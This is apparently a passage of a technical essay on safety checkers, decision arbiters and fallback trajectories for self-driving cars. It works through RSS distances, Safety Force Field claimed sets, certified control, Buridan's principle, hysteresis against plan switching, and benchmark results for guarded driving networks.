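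The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its main controller is complex and highly optimised, while a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

Cars have no equivalent of the 747's controller. Bansal and colleagues write that nobody has yet built a safety controller that can do everything a self-driving car needs without copying most of its driving software. A car's safety controller therefore has a smaller job, such as stopping the car. The decision module is also harder to build. In Simplex, sensor data is converted into a description of the surroundings outside the safety controller, and both controllers depend on that description. In a car, this conversion is the step most likely to go wrong.

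The Carnegie Mellon patent splits the check into several smaller ones, each simple because it covers only one task. Each stage of the software has a primary unit, which produces a path or a trajectory, and a safety gate, which passes the result on only if it is valid. The gate after the planning stage compares the path with the obstacles on the map. The gate after the next stage tests whether the trajectory fits the car's current state and stays within limits on acceleration, deceleration and change of curvature.

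A second chain, with its own gates, prepares a "safing" trajectory for emergencies. A selector sends the car the primary trajectory if that has passed its gates, the safing trajectory if only that one has passed, and a preset default if neither has. Older designs with one planner and one checker shut both down after an error, so they aren't fail-operational. Unlike Mobileye's primary–guardian–fallback design, this one also checks the fallback. If a new safing trajectory fails its check, the gate can send the last valid one, as long as it still fits the car's state.

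A safing trajectory must end with the car stopped. The patent gives the example of a vehicle that swerves around a tree, returns to its original speed, and then encounters a boulder that was beyond sensor range when the swerve began. In the running example, a safing trajectory that passes the obstacle at 25 m/s and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs another 78 m of free road.

All of this assumes that the map contains every obstacle.

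### Calculating a safe following distance

When other cars are moving, the checker needs assumptions about what they will do as well as a grid of free and blocked cells. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proposes a set of such assumptions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, since a car in the middle lane of a motorway can't escape another car that steers into it. RSS therefore requires only that the car never be to blame for a collision.

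For a car that follows another, this means keeping enough distance to stop in time even if the car in front suddenly brakes hard. RSS assumes the worst about the response time as well: until the following car starts to brake, it accelerates as hard as it can. The minimum gap is

*d* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*)

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
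|---|---|---|
| *d* | Minimum gap between the two cars | To be calculated |
| *v* | Speed of the following car | 20 m/s |
| *w* | Speed of the car in front | 20 m/s |
| *t* | Response time of the following car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Highest acceleration of the following car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| *b* | Braking of the following car after that | 4 m/s² |
| *c* | Hardest braking of the car in front | 8 m/s² |

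During the response time, the following car travels 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8, or 55.1 m, to stop. The car in front stops after 20²/16, or 25 m. The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m, which is roughly two seconds of driving.

Most of this distance comes from assuming that the car in front can brake twice as hard as the car behind. The original 2017 formula uses the same braking limit for both cars, and with 8 m/s² for each, the gap shrinks to about 13 m. The formula is simple enough to verify, but the choice of limits determines how strict the checker is. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* leaves this choice to regulation.

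In dense traffic, another driver may merge into the 40 m gap and leave 18 m. That is enough under the laxer limits, but under the stricter ones the car is too close and has to drop back, which opens a gap for the next driver.

### Claiming space on the road

NVIDIA's Safety Force Field applies a similar principle to steering and braking together. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives every road user a safety procedure, which for a car is to brake firmly and hold its course along the road. The checker then works out the car's claimed set, which is all the places the car could be, and when, if it braked anywhere between as hard as the procedure requires and as hard as physically possible. As soon as two road users' claimed sets are about to overlap, both must carry out their safety procedures or do something at least as good.

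Suppose two cars drive towards each other at 20 m/s and the safety procedure is to brake at 4 m/s². Each needs 50 m to stop, so both have to start braking when they are 100 m apart. If one car instead follows the other at the same speed, and the car in front can brake at 8 m/s², the front car can stop in 25 m, so their claimed sets touch at a gap of 50 − 25 = 25 m. RSS gives the same distance when the response time is zero. Nistér and colleagues leave each road user to allow for its own delay.

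The guarantee follows because a claimed set doesn't grow while its owner carries out the safety procedure, so two sets that have only just touched never overlap any further. This holds only if the other road users also carry out their safety procedures.

The Safety Force Field treats lengthwise and sideways motion together, so it allows a car to push diagonally into a congested lane at low speed. A checker that requires a safe distance either lengthwise or sideways would forbid this manoeuvre, because the merging car can't get fully ahead of the car behind before it is partly in that car's lane.

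Like RSS, it starts from what the car has detected. The proof shows that the car responds correctly to the objects in its model of the surroundings, but not that the model is complete.

### Making the planner supply the evidence

Giving the checker its own perception would remove this dependence, but Chow and colleagues argue that such a checker could not have all three of the properties they want. It should be verifiable, meaning simple enough for engineers to prove correct; honest, meaning that it intervenes only when there is a real danger; and sound, meaning that it prevents collisions across a wide range of normal conditions. A checker that is both honest and sound needs sophisticated perception, which makes it too complex to verify.

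Existing systems each lack one of the three properties. An automatic emergency brake with a simple radar isn't sound, because it may brake too late to prevent a collision. RSS can be honest and sound only if it uses the car's full perception, which nobody can verify.

Suppose a checker brakes if more than 10% of the lidar's laser points come back from close ahead. It would miss a motorcycle that reflects fewer points than that. A lower threshold would make it brake for falling snow, and filtering out the snow would make the checker more complicated.

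Chow and colleagues' solution, certified control, leaves the filtering to the planner. With each proposed action, the planner must submit a certificate containing sensor data that shows the action is safe. To show that the car can continue straight ahead, it selects laser points from beyond the stopping distance. The checker tests whether these points span the width and height of the lane and are dense enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size.

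The planner can leave out the snowflakes, but it can't hide a parked car. If it left out the lidar points on the car, there would be a gap in the evidence and the checker would reject the certificate. The planner couldn't fill that gap with measurements from behind the car, because no laser beam can reach there, and it couldn't invent measurements, because the lidar signs them cryptographically.

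Chow and colleagues built this for a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, with confetti as snow, so it is still far from use in a car on a motorway. The certificate also shows only that the lane is empty now, not that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there. Bansal and colleagues point out that when the planner fails to produce a valid certificate, the car has to intervene even if the road is clear.

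Their own design gives the safety layer a simple perception system after all, but with a narrower task. The system uses a verifiable lidar algorithm that detects obstacles without classifying them. The changing classifications in the Uber crash in Tempe would not have affected such an algorithm.

### Who is right when they disagree

When the checker rejects a plan, either module could be wrong. Suppose 1 plan in 100,000 is unsafe, and the checker rejects 99% of unsafe plans and 1 in 1,000 safe ones. It would reject about 100 safe plans for every unsafe one, so the planner would be right in about 99% of the disagreements. The car should still follow the checker if carrying out an unsafe plan is more than about 100 times as harmful as rejecting a safe one.

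A checker's error rate depends partly on how strict it is. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tests this with a system that supervises a learned driving network without retraining it. A separate detector builds a model of the surroundings, and a rule-based checker uses that model to score each proposed trajectory from 0 to 1. The score is zero if the checker predicts a collision, the path ends off the road, or the path endangers a pedestrian. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5) and lane keeping (2).

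The checker rejects every trajectory that scores below 0.43. A trajectory that fails the time-to-collision test for another vehicle can still clear this threshold, because full marks for progress and lane keeping add up to 7/12, or 0.58. With a threshold of 0.60, the checker would reject every trajectory that fails that test.

If the checker rejects all the network's proposals, a vision-language model (a general AI model that processes images and text) picks one of fifteen recovery manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on one side. The checker tests these manoeuvres too, and if it rejects them all, the car brakes.

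The following results come from 34 routes in Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark in which each hazard appears once in a familiar form and once with unfamiliar objects or layouts. The published rates are converted into counts.

| Threshold | Successful routes | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 29 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.43 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 28 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 1 | 8 |
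| 0.84 | 22 | 0 | 12 |

The strictest checker prevented every collision, but the car failed to finish 12 routes in time and completed fewer routes than it did with the laxest checker. The three middle thresholds differed by only one or two successful routes, so the test can't show which of them is best.

A strict checker interferes less with completing routes when the car has alternatives to braking. On the full set of 200 routes, the network alone had 0.445 collisions per route and succeeded on 63.4% of routes. Adding the checker, with braking as the only alternative, cut collisions to 0.095 per route but lowered the success rate to 60.0%. Improving the model of the surroundings cut collisions to 0.050 and raised the success rate to 74.0%. The recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate to 83.4%, but collisions rose to 0.145 because the car now tried to get past obstacles instead of waiting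 behind them.

*AutoAgent0* also reports a test of RSS as the checker. Using RSS lowered the success rate on 160 routes from 63.8% to 55.6%. This is weak evidence against RSS, because RSS could not overrule the network's plan in this test. The car braked only if braking scored higher than that plan. In one scenario, RSS called for braking as animals crossed the road, but the network's plan scored higher and the car hit them.

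These results don't show how the recovery would work on a real road, because the simulator pauses while the vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre. Choosing took a median of 4.2 seconds, and a car at 25 m/s travels 105 m in that time.

### When both rely on the same faulty picture

If the perception module misses an obstacle, a checker that uses the same perception as the planner will not reject a plan to drive through the obstacle. Suppose 70% of a planner's unsafe plans result from perception errors. Even a perfect checker that uses the same perception can reject only the other 30%.

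*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) provides a way to estimate this share. Look kept the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end model that detects objects and then plans, and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. Each one combined one of four methods for finding a path with one of four for choosing the car's motion along it. Look tested them in 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs camera images from real drives and adds other cars.

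Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best was a textbook planner that searches for a path a car can physically drive and then optimises the trajectory along it. It scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD. It did especially well with stationary cars, hitting them in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner hit them in 31 with the same detections.

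UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these (17%), the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so UniAD's planner must have been at fault. These are the crashes that a checker using the same perception could most plausibly prevent. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment can't show whether perception or planning was to blame, so the share of planning errors could be much higher than 17%.

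Explicit rules help little when the forecasts they use are wrong. The textbook planner gained nothing against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD's perception didn't predict that they would turn. A checker with the same forecasts would have approved the same plans.

The results of *AutoAgent0* also suggest that perception is the limiting factor in performance. When the system received a perfect model of its surroundings from the simulator, its success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3% and collisions fell from 0.145 to 0.110 per route. A stricter threshold reduces collisions but causes more timeouts, whereas better perception can improve both safety and progress.

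### Replacing a command with the nearest safe one

A checker can correct the command that the car is about to carry out instead of rejecting the whole plan. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) attaches such a checker to TFv6, an end-to-end network that uses cameras, lidar and radar, without retraining the network.

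The guard treats each command as two numbers between −1 and 1. The first ranges from full braking to full throttle, and the second is the steering. Four rules limit the first number, one each for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. A fifth rule limits the steering more tightly as the car gets faster. If a command breaks any of these limits, the guard replaces it with the closest command that satisfies them all. For example, if the network outputs a throttle of 0.6 and the red-light rule allows at most −0.3, the guard brakes at 0.3 and leaves the steering unchanged.

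The obstacle rule requires a distance similar to that in RSS. With the numbers from the earlier example, it gives 35 m instead of 40 m, because it doesn't assume that the car accelerates during the response time. It applies only to obstacles near the path that the network plans to follow, so the guard doesn't brake for every parked car at the side of a bend. When the network is clearly steering around an obstacle, the guard narrows the zone it checks and lets the manoeuvre continue.

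A rule that picks the closest safe option seems to work poorly when left and right are equally close. In the running example, a car aimed at the centre of the obstacle would have to move 2 m to either side. Even if the car were slightly off centre, small measurement errors could change which side appears closer from one cycle to the next.

This guard avoids the tie because it never chooses a side. Each rule limits either the throttle and brakes or the steering, so the permitted commands form a rectangle. Because a rectangle is convex, exactly one permitted command is closest to any given command. But a convex set can't allow both left and right while ruling out straight on, so if the network steers straight at the obstacle, the guard can only brake. The Safety Force Field also falls back on braking when cars close in from both sides, and uses the shape of the road to decide the steering.

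Correcting the two numbers separately could also leave the car needing more grip than its tyres have, as in the earlier case of steering from one plan and braking from another. The guard can add hard braking to the network's steering in the middle of a swerve, and its steering limit depends on speed but not on how hard the car is braking.

On Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes, the guard raised TFv6's success rate from 70.7% to 81.3%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with objects such as barriers from 15.0% to 7.7%. In one case, the network accelerated towards a painted wall that it treated as open road. The radar had detected something solid, and the guard braked because one of its rules uses radar detections even when the camera software recognises nothing.

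With the guard, the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. When the network planned to drive into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car, because it cannot produce a different route. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the figures for TFv6 alone come from a public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves.

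### Does a better model make the checker unnecessary?

There is a good case for leaving the checker out once the end-to-end model is good enough. Guan and colleagues note that the interfaces between modules can discard sensor information. A checker that receives only boxes and speeds has less information than a network that uses the full images, which might show that a pedestrian has seen the car and is waiting. When their outputs conflict, the network's may well be based on better evidence.

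The case gets stronger as the network improves, because a smaller share of the checker's rejections are correct. In the earlier calculation, about 1 rejection in 100 was correct. If the network makes unsafe plans ten times less often and the checker stays the same, only about 1 in 1,000 is correct. At some point, the needless braking does more harm than the remaining unsafe plans. If most of those plans result from missed obstacles, a checker that relies on the same perception system wouldn't catch them.

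The table tests this argument on four learned drivers, with success rates on Fail2Drive's familiar and unfamiliar routes.

| Learned driver | Added system | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | AutoAgent0 | 36.3% → 69.0% | 27.6% → 69.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | AutoAgent0 | 74.0% → 85.7% | 52.7% → 81.0% |
| BridgeDrive | AutoAgent0 | 95.0% → 95.3% | 75.0% → 85.3% |
| TFv6 | Guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues | 93.3% → 92.3% | 70.7% → 81.3% |

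The argument holds up well on familiar routes, where the two best drivers gained almost nothing or got slightly worse. On unfamiliar routes, both gained more than 10 percentage points. The calculation above uses a single average rate of unsafe plans, but learned drivers make far more unsafe plans in scenes unlike their training data, so a rejection is most likely to be correct there. AutoAgent0's gains don't come only from checking, because it also adds a detector and recovery manoeuvres, whereas the guard on TFv6 is closer to a test of checking alone.

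Look's experiment suggests that a network may not use all the information it has. UniAD's planner drove into stationary cars even though UniAD's own perception had provided the textbook planner with information about them. But UniAD dates from 2023, and WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than every textbook planner. Learned planning is evidently improving. None of these experiments tested a large commercial model or a car on a real road.

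Even if a network outperformed every checker in simulation, its developers would still have to show that it is safe. A checker can help because engineers can trace each intervention to a rule. It helps less if it relies on learned perception, which engineers can't verify either, and most when it relies on simple physical evidence, such as a radar echo from a solid object or laser beams that have crossed an empty lane. NVIDIA runs a classical safety stack alongside its end-to-end driver, which is consistent with this reasoning, although the company's description doesn't include how often the classical stack intervenes or how often it is right.

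## Deciding in time and sticking to the decision

A checker may accept both plans in the running example, but the car can still hit the obstacle if the arbiter chooses between left and right too late or keeps changing its choice.

### Buridan's Principle

An old puzzle describes a donkey that starves between two equal bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argued that all physical systems face a similar problem. If a system chooses between separate options based on a quantity that varies continuously, such as a position, no time limit can guarantee that it will always have chosen by then.

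One of Lamport's examples is a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who must pass it on the left or the right. If he keeps his speed constant, some starting positions lead into the tree:

1. The car's sideways position when it reaches the tree depends on its sideways position at the start.
2. If the car starts far enough to the left, it passes on the left. If it starts far enough to the right, it passes on the right.
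3. The dependence is continuous, so a tiny change in the starting position can't make the final position jump from one side of the tree to the other.
4. As the starting position shifts from left to right, the final position must therefore take every value in between, including the position of the tree.
5. Because the tree has a width, a whole range of starting positions ends in a collision.

The argument applies to any method the driver uses to decide, however clever. It doesn't show how wide the range is, and the range may be extremely narrow.

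A driver who can slow down never has to hit the tree. He continuously adjusts his speed according to how close he will come to the tree, so that he stops before hitting it. He might then wait there for a long time without choosing a side. Lamport considers a long wait much less likely than a collision would be if the driver tried to decide without stopping.

### Why noise and a rule for undecided cases don't help

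Lamport argues that a rule such as "stop if you can't decide" doesn't solve the problem, because the driver must then decide whether he is undecided. At a railway crossing, for instance, he may hesitate over whether he can tell if there is time to cross, and end up on the track. Slowing down for the tree works because it is gradual and doesn't depend on a yes-or-no judgement.

Noise is another proposed remedy, but it doesn't rule out a system staying undecided by chance. Lamport agrees that noise prevents anyone from keeping a system undecided on purpose, just as small vibrations prevent anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge. But if the ball lands near the edge by chance, a vibration is as likely to keep it there as to push it off.

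The probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time, because any small imbalance between the two options grows by a constant factor each nanosecond. If that factor is ten, a circuit that stays undecided one nanosecond longer must have started ten times closer to perfect balance, which is about ten times less likely. Three extra nanoseconds therefore make a failure about a thousand times rarer. Lamport suspects that some computers failed once or twice a week before their designers understood this.

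Designers can make this kind of failure negligible in a car's computer. Once sensor readings are stored as digital numbers, software can compare the scores of two plans in a fixed time. But the arbiter compares them again in every cycle, and its choice can alternate between them until it is too late to carry out either. Lamport describes the same behaviour in a hesitant driver, who might switch several times between the brake and the accelerator.

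### The last points for stopping and steering

The deadline for a decision depends on the car's speed and its tyres. At 25 m/s, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 25² / (2 × 6), or 52 m, to stop.

To pass the obstacle, the car has to move 2.5 m sideways and straighten up again. It accelerates sideways for the first half of the manoeuvre and slows its sideways movement in the second. At 4 m/s², this takes 2 × √(2.5 / 4), or 1.58 seconds, during which the car travels 40 m.

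The car must therefore start braking at least 52 m before the obstacle to stop in time, or start steering at least 40 m before it to go around. It covers the 12 m between these points in about half a second, or five planning cycles, during which it can avoid the obstacle only by steering.

At lower speeds, stopping takes less room than swerving, because stopping distance increases with the square of the speed, while swerving distance increases only in proportion to it. The two distances are equal at 2 × 6 × 1.58, or about 19 m/s (68 km/h).

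Braking still helps after the car has passed the last point at which it could stop in time. If the car is travelling at 25 m/s and starts braking at 6 m/s² when it is 45 m from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at √(25² − 2 × 6 × 45), or about 9 m/s (33 km/h), with only 14% of its original kinetic energy.

These figures leave out several things:

- **Reaction time.** The Sony Honda computer's average delay of 296 milliseconds from image to plan moves both deadlines 7.4 m further from the obstacle.
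- **Delays in the brakes and steering.** Neither responds instantly. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022) reports that the steering lagged in tests, and that braking the wheels on one side harder reduced this problem.
- **Changing grip.** On a wet road, the car may be unable to brake at 6 m/s² or swerve at 4 m/s². With brakes that reach 8 m/s², it could stop in 39 m, and the half second in which only steering works would disappear.
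- **The car's shape.** The calculation treats the car as if it always pointed straight ahead. It also requires the car to finish the swerve before it reaches the obstacle, although it could finish straightening up beside it. The real deadline for steering may therefore be somewhat later.

Published crossover speeds vary for similar reasons. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites a study in which either braking or steering alone was acceptable up to 18.6 m/s. In the simulations of *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020), swerving needed less room than braking above 8 m/s, and stronger braking raised this crossover speed. An arbiter should therefore calculate its deadlines from the current speed and grip instead of using a fixed distance.

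### Braking while the choice is still open

The car should start braking before the arbiter resolves the conflict. If it brakes at 6 m/s² from the 52 m point, it stops just short of the obstacle even if the arbiter never reaches a decision.

Braking also gives the arbiter a full second to choose a side, compared with half a second if the car doesn't slow down. After that second, the car has slowed to 19 m/s and has 30 m left, which is just enough for the swerve at that speed. This calculation assumes the car releases the brakes to swerve. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, it could brake and swerve at once, because the combined acceleration of 7.2 m/s² is just within the tyres' limit of 7.8 m/s².

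*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a driver model with a similar order, in which the driver brakes first and steers only once braking can no longer prevent the collision. An arbiter can steer earlier, as soon as one side is safe to steer toward.

As with Lamport's tree, the braking should be gradual. The arbiter can limit the car's speed based on how widely its current course will clear the obstacle. The limit is strictest when the car is heading for the middle of the obstacle, and disappears when the car will pass it by a safe margin. Small changes in the estimated course then change the braking only slightly.

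Early braking slows traffic behind and may turn out to be unnecessary, but the arbiter can begin gently. From 80 m away, the car needs to decelerate at only 3.9 m/s² to stop in time.

### Breaking ties and ruling out reversals

If both plans are safe and about equally good, more analysis won't produce a better choice, so designers should choose a rule for ties in advance. For example, the car could pass on the side away from oncoming traffic, or on the side it is already moving towards. DAMN's vote against reversing the current turn has a similar effect.

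Such a rule should apply only to ties. Lamport notes that always passing on the right would remove the decision, but no driver would do that if the tree stood at the right-hand edge of the road. Even when the rule is restricted to ties, the choice can still switch between cycles. If the arbiter prefers the right whenever the costs differ by less than 5%, noise can move the difference above and below 5% from one cycle to the next. To keep the same answer over many cycles, the arbiter must also remember its previous choice.

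The arbiter also needs a point after which it cannot change its decision. The table uses the same limits of 6 m/s² for braking and 4 m/s² for sideways acceleration.

| Manoeuvre at 25 m/s | Latest start before the obstacle | Latest start with a delay of 296 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Change sides halfway through a swerve | 76 m | 83 m |
| Change sides after completing a swerve | 56 m | 63 m |
| Stop | 52 m | 59 m |
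| Swerve from the middle to either side | 40 m | 47 m |

A car that has moved 2.5 m to the left must move 5 m to reach the right-hand path, which takes 2.24 seconds. A car halfway through the swerve needs longer, because it is moving left at 3.2 m/s and has to stop that movement first.

Changing sides therefore becomes impossible before stopping does. Once the car has passed that point, the arbiter should choose only between continuing on the chosen side and braking. It has to recalculate the point in every cycle from the car's sideways position and speed, because the distance alone doesn't determine whether the car can still reach the other side.

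### How two good plans can produce a collision

Alternating between the left and right plans has almost the same effect as averaging them. If the arbiter switches plans every 100 milliseconds, and each plan accelerates the car toward its own side at 4 m/s², the car gains 0.4 m/s of sideways speed in one cycle and loses it in the next. It drifts only 4 cm in each pair of cycles, or about 32 cm over the last 40 m, and hits the obstacle close to the middle.

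Real plans wouldn't alternate this regularly, but measurement errors can have a similar effect, as Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues explain in *Hybrid MPC* (2007). Suppose a controller chooses between left and right using only the car's measured position. A line then separates the positions where it would go left from those where it would go right. When the car is close to this line, a small error can make it appear to be on the other side, so the controller steers it back towards the line. A sequence of such errors can keep the car near the line until it crashes.

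Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that no controller without memory can reliably steer a car around an obstacle in continuous time, because arbitrarily small measurement errors can keep the car from its target. Replanning more often makes it easier for errors to do this, because the car moves less between measurements and even smaller errors are enough to reverse that movement.

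Hysteresis widens the line into a band. The controller keeps its current choice until the measured position is beyond the far edge of the band. Tuna and colleagues tested this with a simulated vehicle that moved forward at constant speed and had to pass above or below an obstacle of height 1. The measurement errors ranged from −0.8 to 0.8. Each crash figure in the table is out of 50,000 runs.

| Width of the band | Crashes, slowest replanning | Average switches | Crashes, fastest replanning | Average switches |
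|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no hysteresis) | 5,110 | 2.61 | 6,125 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 1,575 | 1.13 | 2,638 | 101 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 0.46 | 298 | 17.7 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.54 |

Without hysteresis, replanning a hundred times as often increased crashes by a fifth. The widest hysteresis band prevented all crashes, even though the guarantee Tuna and colleagues derive for this vehicle would cover errors only up to 0.75.

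We can infer little about real cars from the crash rates, because the simulated errors were very large. If the obstacle's height represents the 4 m forbidden strip in the running example, the errors would be up to 3.2 m. The simulation also generated new random errors in every cycle. A sensor with a constant error would cause less switching but could keep the car on the wrong side.

Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, prove that a vehicle can use hysteresis to avoid any number of separate oval obstacles and still reach its target. They model the vehicle as a point that can change direction instantly, so the proof doesn't cover a car that needs 40 m to swerve.

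### How strongly to favour the current plan

Many planners compare costs instead of positions, and they can apply hysteresis by lowering the current plan's cost. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner for mobile robots that multiplies the cost of the previously chosen route by 0.75. If the robot is passing a pedestrian on the left at a cost of 10, it switches to the right only if passing there costs less than 7.5. De Groot and colleagues warn that frequent switching can lead to collisions even if the robot always follows the lowest-cost trajectory.

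The planner has to recognise the same choice from one cycle to the next, even though the exact trajectory changes. It treats two trajectories as the same choice if one can be gradually reshaped into the other without crossing an obstacle. Two paths that pass to the left of a pedestrian therefore count as one choice, and a path that passes to the right counts as another.

A designer can also add a fixed penalty for changing plans. With a penalty of 2, the robot would switch if passing on the right had a cost below 8. A fixed penalty still works when all costs are close to zero, whereas a percentage discount then makes almost no difference.

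A minimum holding time is simpler still, since the car follows each plan for a set number of cycles before considering another. But Tuna and colleagues point out that this can be harmful when conditions change quickly. They suggest remembering the previous plan while checking the surroundings every cycle, and replacing the plan only if it scores clearly worse than the best new one. The Safety Shell similarly exempts switches made for safety from its two-second wait before returning to a preferred channel.

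Tuna and colleagues also tested memory against a moving obstacle that kept shifting into the vehicle's way, like a pedestrian who steps to the same side as the person walking towards them. A vehicle that planned from scratch in every cycle kept changing direction and never got past. A vehicle with a memory of five planned steps stayed on one side and reached its target. It would have changed its plan only if the old plan's penalty score had been more than 1.4 times that of the best alternative.

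End-to-end models can have the same problem if they pick the highest-scoring trajectory anew for each camera frame. In *Don't Shake the Wheel*, Song, Jia and colleagues (2025) instead select the candidate closest to the previous trajectory. They measure closeness by the largest gap between the two paths, so a path that starts similarly but later turns the other way counts as far away. The network then combines this candidate with information from earlier plans, generates new trajectories and picks the best.

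On recorded turns, their model had a 26% lower collision rate than SparseDrive, the model it builds on. That test covered only 17 scenes, and the car didn't follow the planned trajectories. In a simulator where it did, the success rate improved by up to 16.3%. The model also includes training against noisy detections, so the improvement can't all be due to sticking to earlier plans.

### Joining a new plan to the old one

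While the car's computer works out a new plan, the car keeps following the old one. If the new plan goes around the other side of an obstacle, the car has to correct its course abruptly.

Robots controlled by learned networks have the same difficulty. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) gives an example in which a network generates a short sequence of actions at a time, and the old sequence passes above an obstacle while the new one passes below it. Blending the two produces poor actions. Carrying out more of each sequence before replanning makes the robot slower to respond to new information, but carrying out less makes it more likely to jump between plans.

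A method called real-time chunking fixes the actions that a robot will carry out while its network calculates the next ones, and makes the network continue from those fixed actions. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that this adds computing time, and instead trains the network in advance to cope with the delay. A car can do the equivalent by starting each new plan from the position, speed and direction the car will have when the plan takes effect.

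### When to abandon a plan

Too much hysteresis makes a car stick to its plan after the reason for it has gone. Tuna and colleagues describe such a system as "obstinate rather than decisive". In the running example, another vehicle might move into the space on the left just after the arbiter chooses it. A large discount for the current plan would then be dangerous, so the arbiter needs separate conditions that end a plan regardless of its cost.

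Qiu and Schotten (2026), in *Steins; Gate Drive*, attach such conditions to plans from a large language model, which is too slow to react to traffic directly. The model chooses early between several predicted futures, including some in which another car brakes hard or cuts in. The system stores the choice together with these items:

- a time limit,
- validity conditions, which must remain true, such as a gap of at least 12 m to the car ahead,
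- abort conditions, which end the plan as soon as one becomes true, such as a time to collision below 2 seconds,
- a fallback action,
- an authority level, which sets how far the situation may drift from the forecast.

The system checks the stored plan at every step. If the plan has expired, a condition fails or the situation has drifted too far, the car carries out the fallback action and requests a new plan. A high authority level allows more drift but can't override an abort condition.

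Qiu and Schotten tested how long the car could reuse a plan on a simulated three-lane motorway. They define effective lag as the time the language model needs to produce a plan minus the time the car may reuse it. A negative value means the stored plan lasts longer than the model takes to produce a new one.

| Maximum reuse of a plan | Effective lag | Average speed | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
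| 1 s | 3.07 s | 73.4 km/h | 10 of 10 |
| 2 s | 1.97 s | 70.2 km/h | 10 of 10 |
| 4 s | −0.01 s | 68.7 km/h | 10 of 10 |
| 8 s | −3.98 s | 67.1 km/h | 10 of 10 |
| 12 s | −7.79 s | 50.0 km/h | 10 of 10 |

The effective lag falls almost entirely because it is calculated by subtracting the reuse time. Adding that time back gives about 4 seconds in every row, so the language model didn't get faster. A car at 25 m/s travels 100 m in 4 seconds, so the fast checks have to work without the model.

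The collision figures are weak evidence that the conditions keep the car safe. Ten runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision-free rate as low as 72%. The language model also avoided every collision when it chose each action without a stored plan, and Qiu and Schotten don't claim that their design is safer. The simulator had no perception errors, so the tests don't show what happens when the car misjudges a condition.

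Fixed thresholds can also cause rapid switching. If the measured gap fluctuates around 12 m, the car could repeatedly abandon and resume the same plan. Hysteresis applied in only one direction can prevent this without delaying the response to danger. For example, the car could abandon the plan as soon as the gap falls below 12 m, but resume it only after the gap has stayed above 15 m for half a second.

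## What the car does when no plan is accepted

A checker can reject every new plan in a cycle just as the car's previous plan reaches its time limit. The car is still moving and needs a command, so designers prepare fallbacks and rank them from least to most disruptive.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) adds such a ranking to arbitration graphs, the trees of behaviours and arbiters that Mosaic also uses. Spieker developed the method in his doctoral dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Verhaltensentscheidung für automatisierte Fahrzeuge mittels Arbitrationsgraphen*, written under his former name, Orzechowski. In it, he sets out the condition for each level and tests the design by deliberately damaging the car's plans.

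### Three levels of fallback

In each cycle, every behaviour in this design, such as following the lane or changing to the left lane, supplies a planned trajectory and a fail-safe trajectory. The car normally follows the planned one. On the fail-safe trajectory, the car starts out identically and then brakes as hard as possible along the same path. This shared start lets a car that has followed the planned trajectory for one cycle still switch to the fail-safe one in the next.

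The checker first tests whether the trajectories have the correct format and whether the car can physically drive them. It then compares the space the car would cover on the fail-safe trajectory with all the space that road users with right of way could reach. If the two overlap, it rejects the plan. The car may therefore begin an optimistic manoeuvre only if it can safely abandon it.

| Level | What the car does | Condition for using it |
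|---|---|---|
| Continue the last plan | Follows the previous cycle's trajectory and calculates a new fail-safe trajectory to go with it | The plan is not too old, the car can still drive it, and it passes the checker |
| Follow the stored fail-safe trajectory | Brakes along the path from the previous cycle | The car was carrying out a manoeuvre in the previous cycle, and the stored trajectory still passes the checker |
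| Emergency stop | Brakes as hard as possible in a straight line | The car knows its own position and motion |

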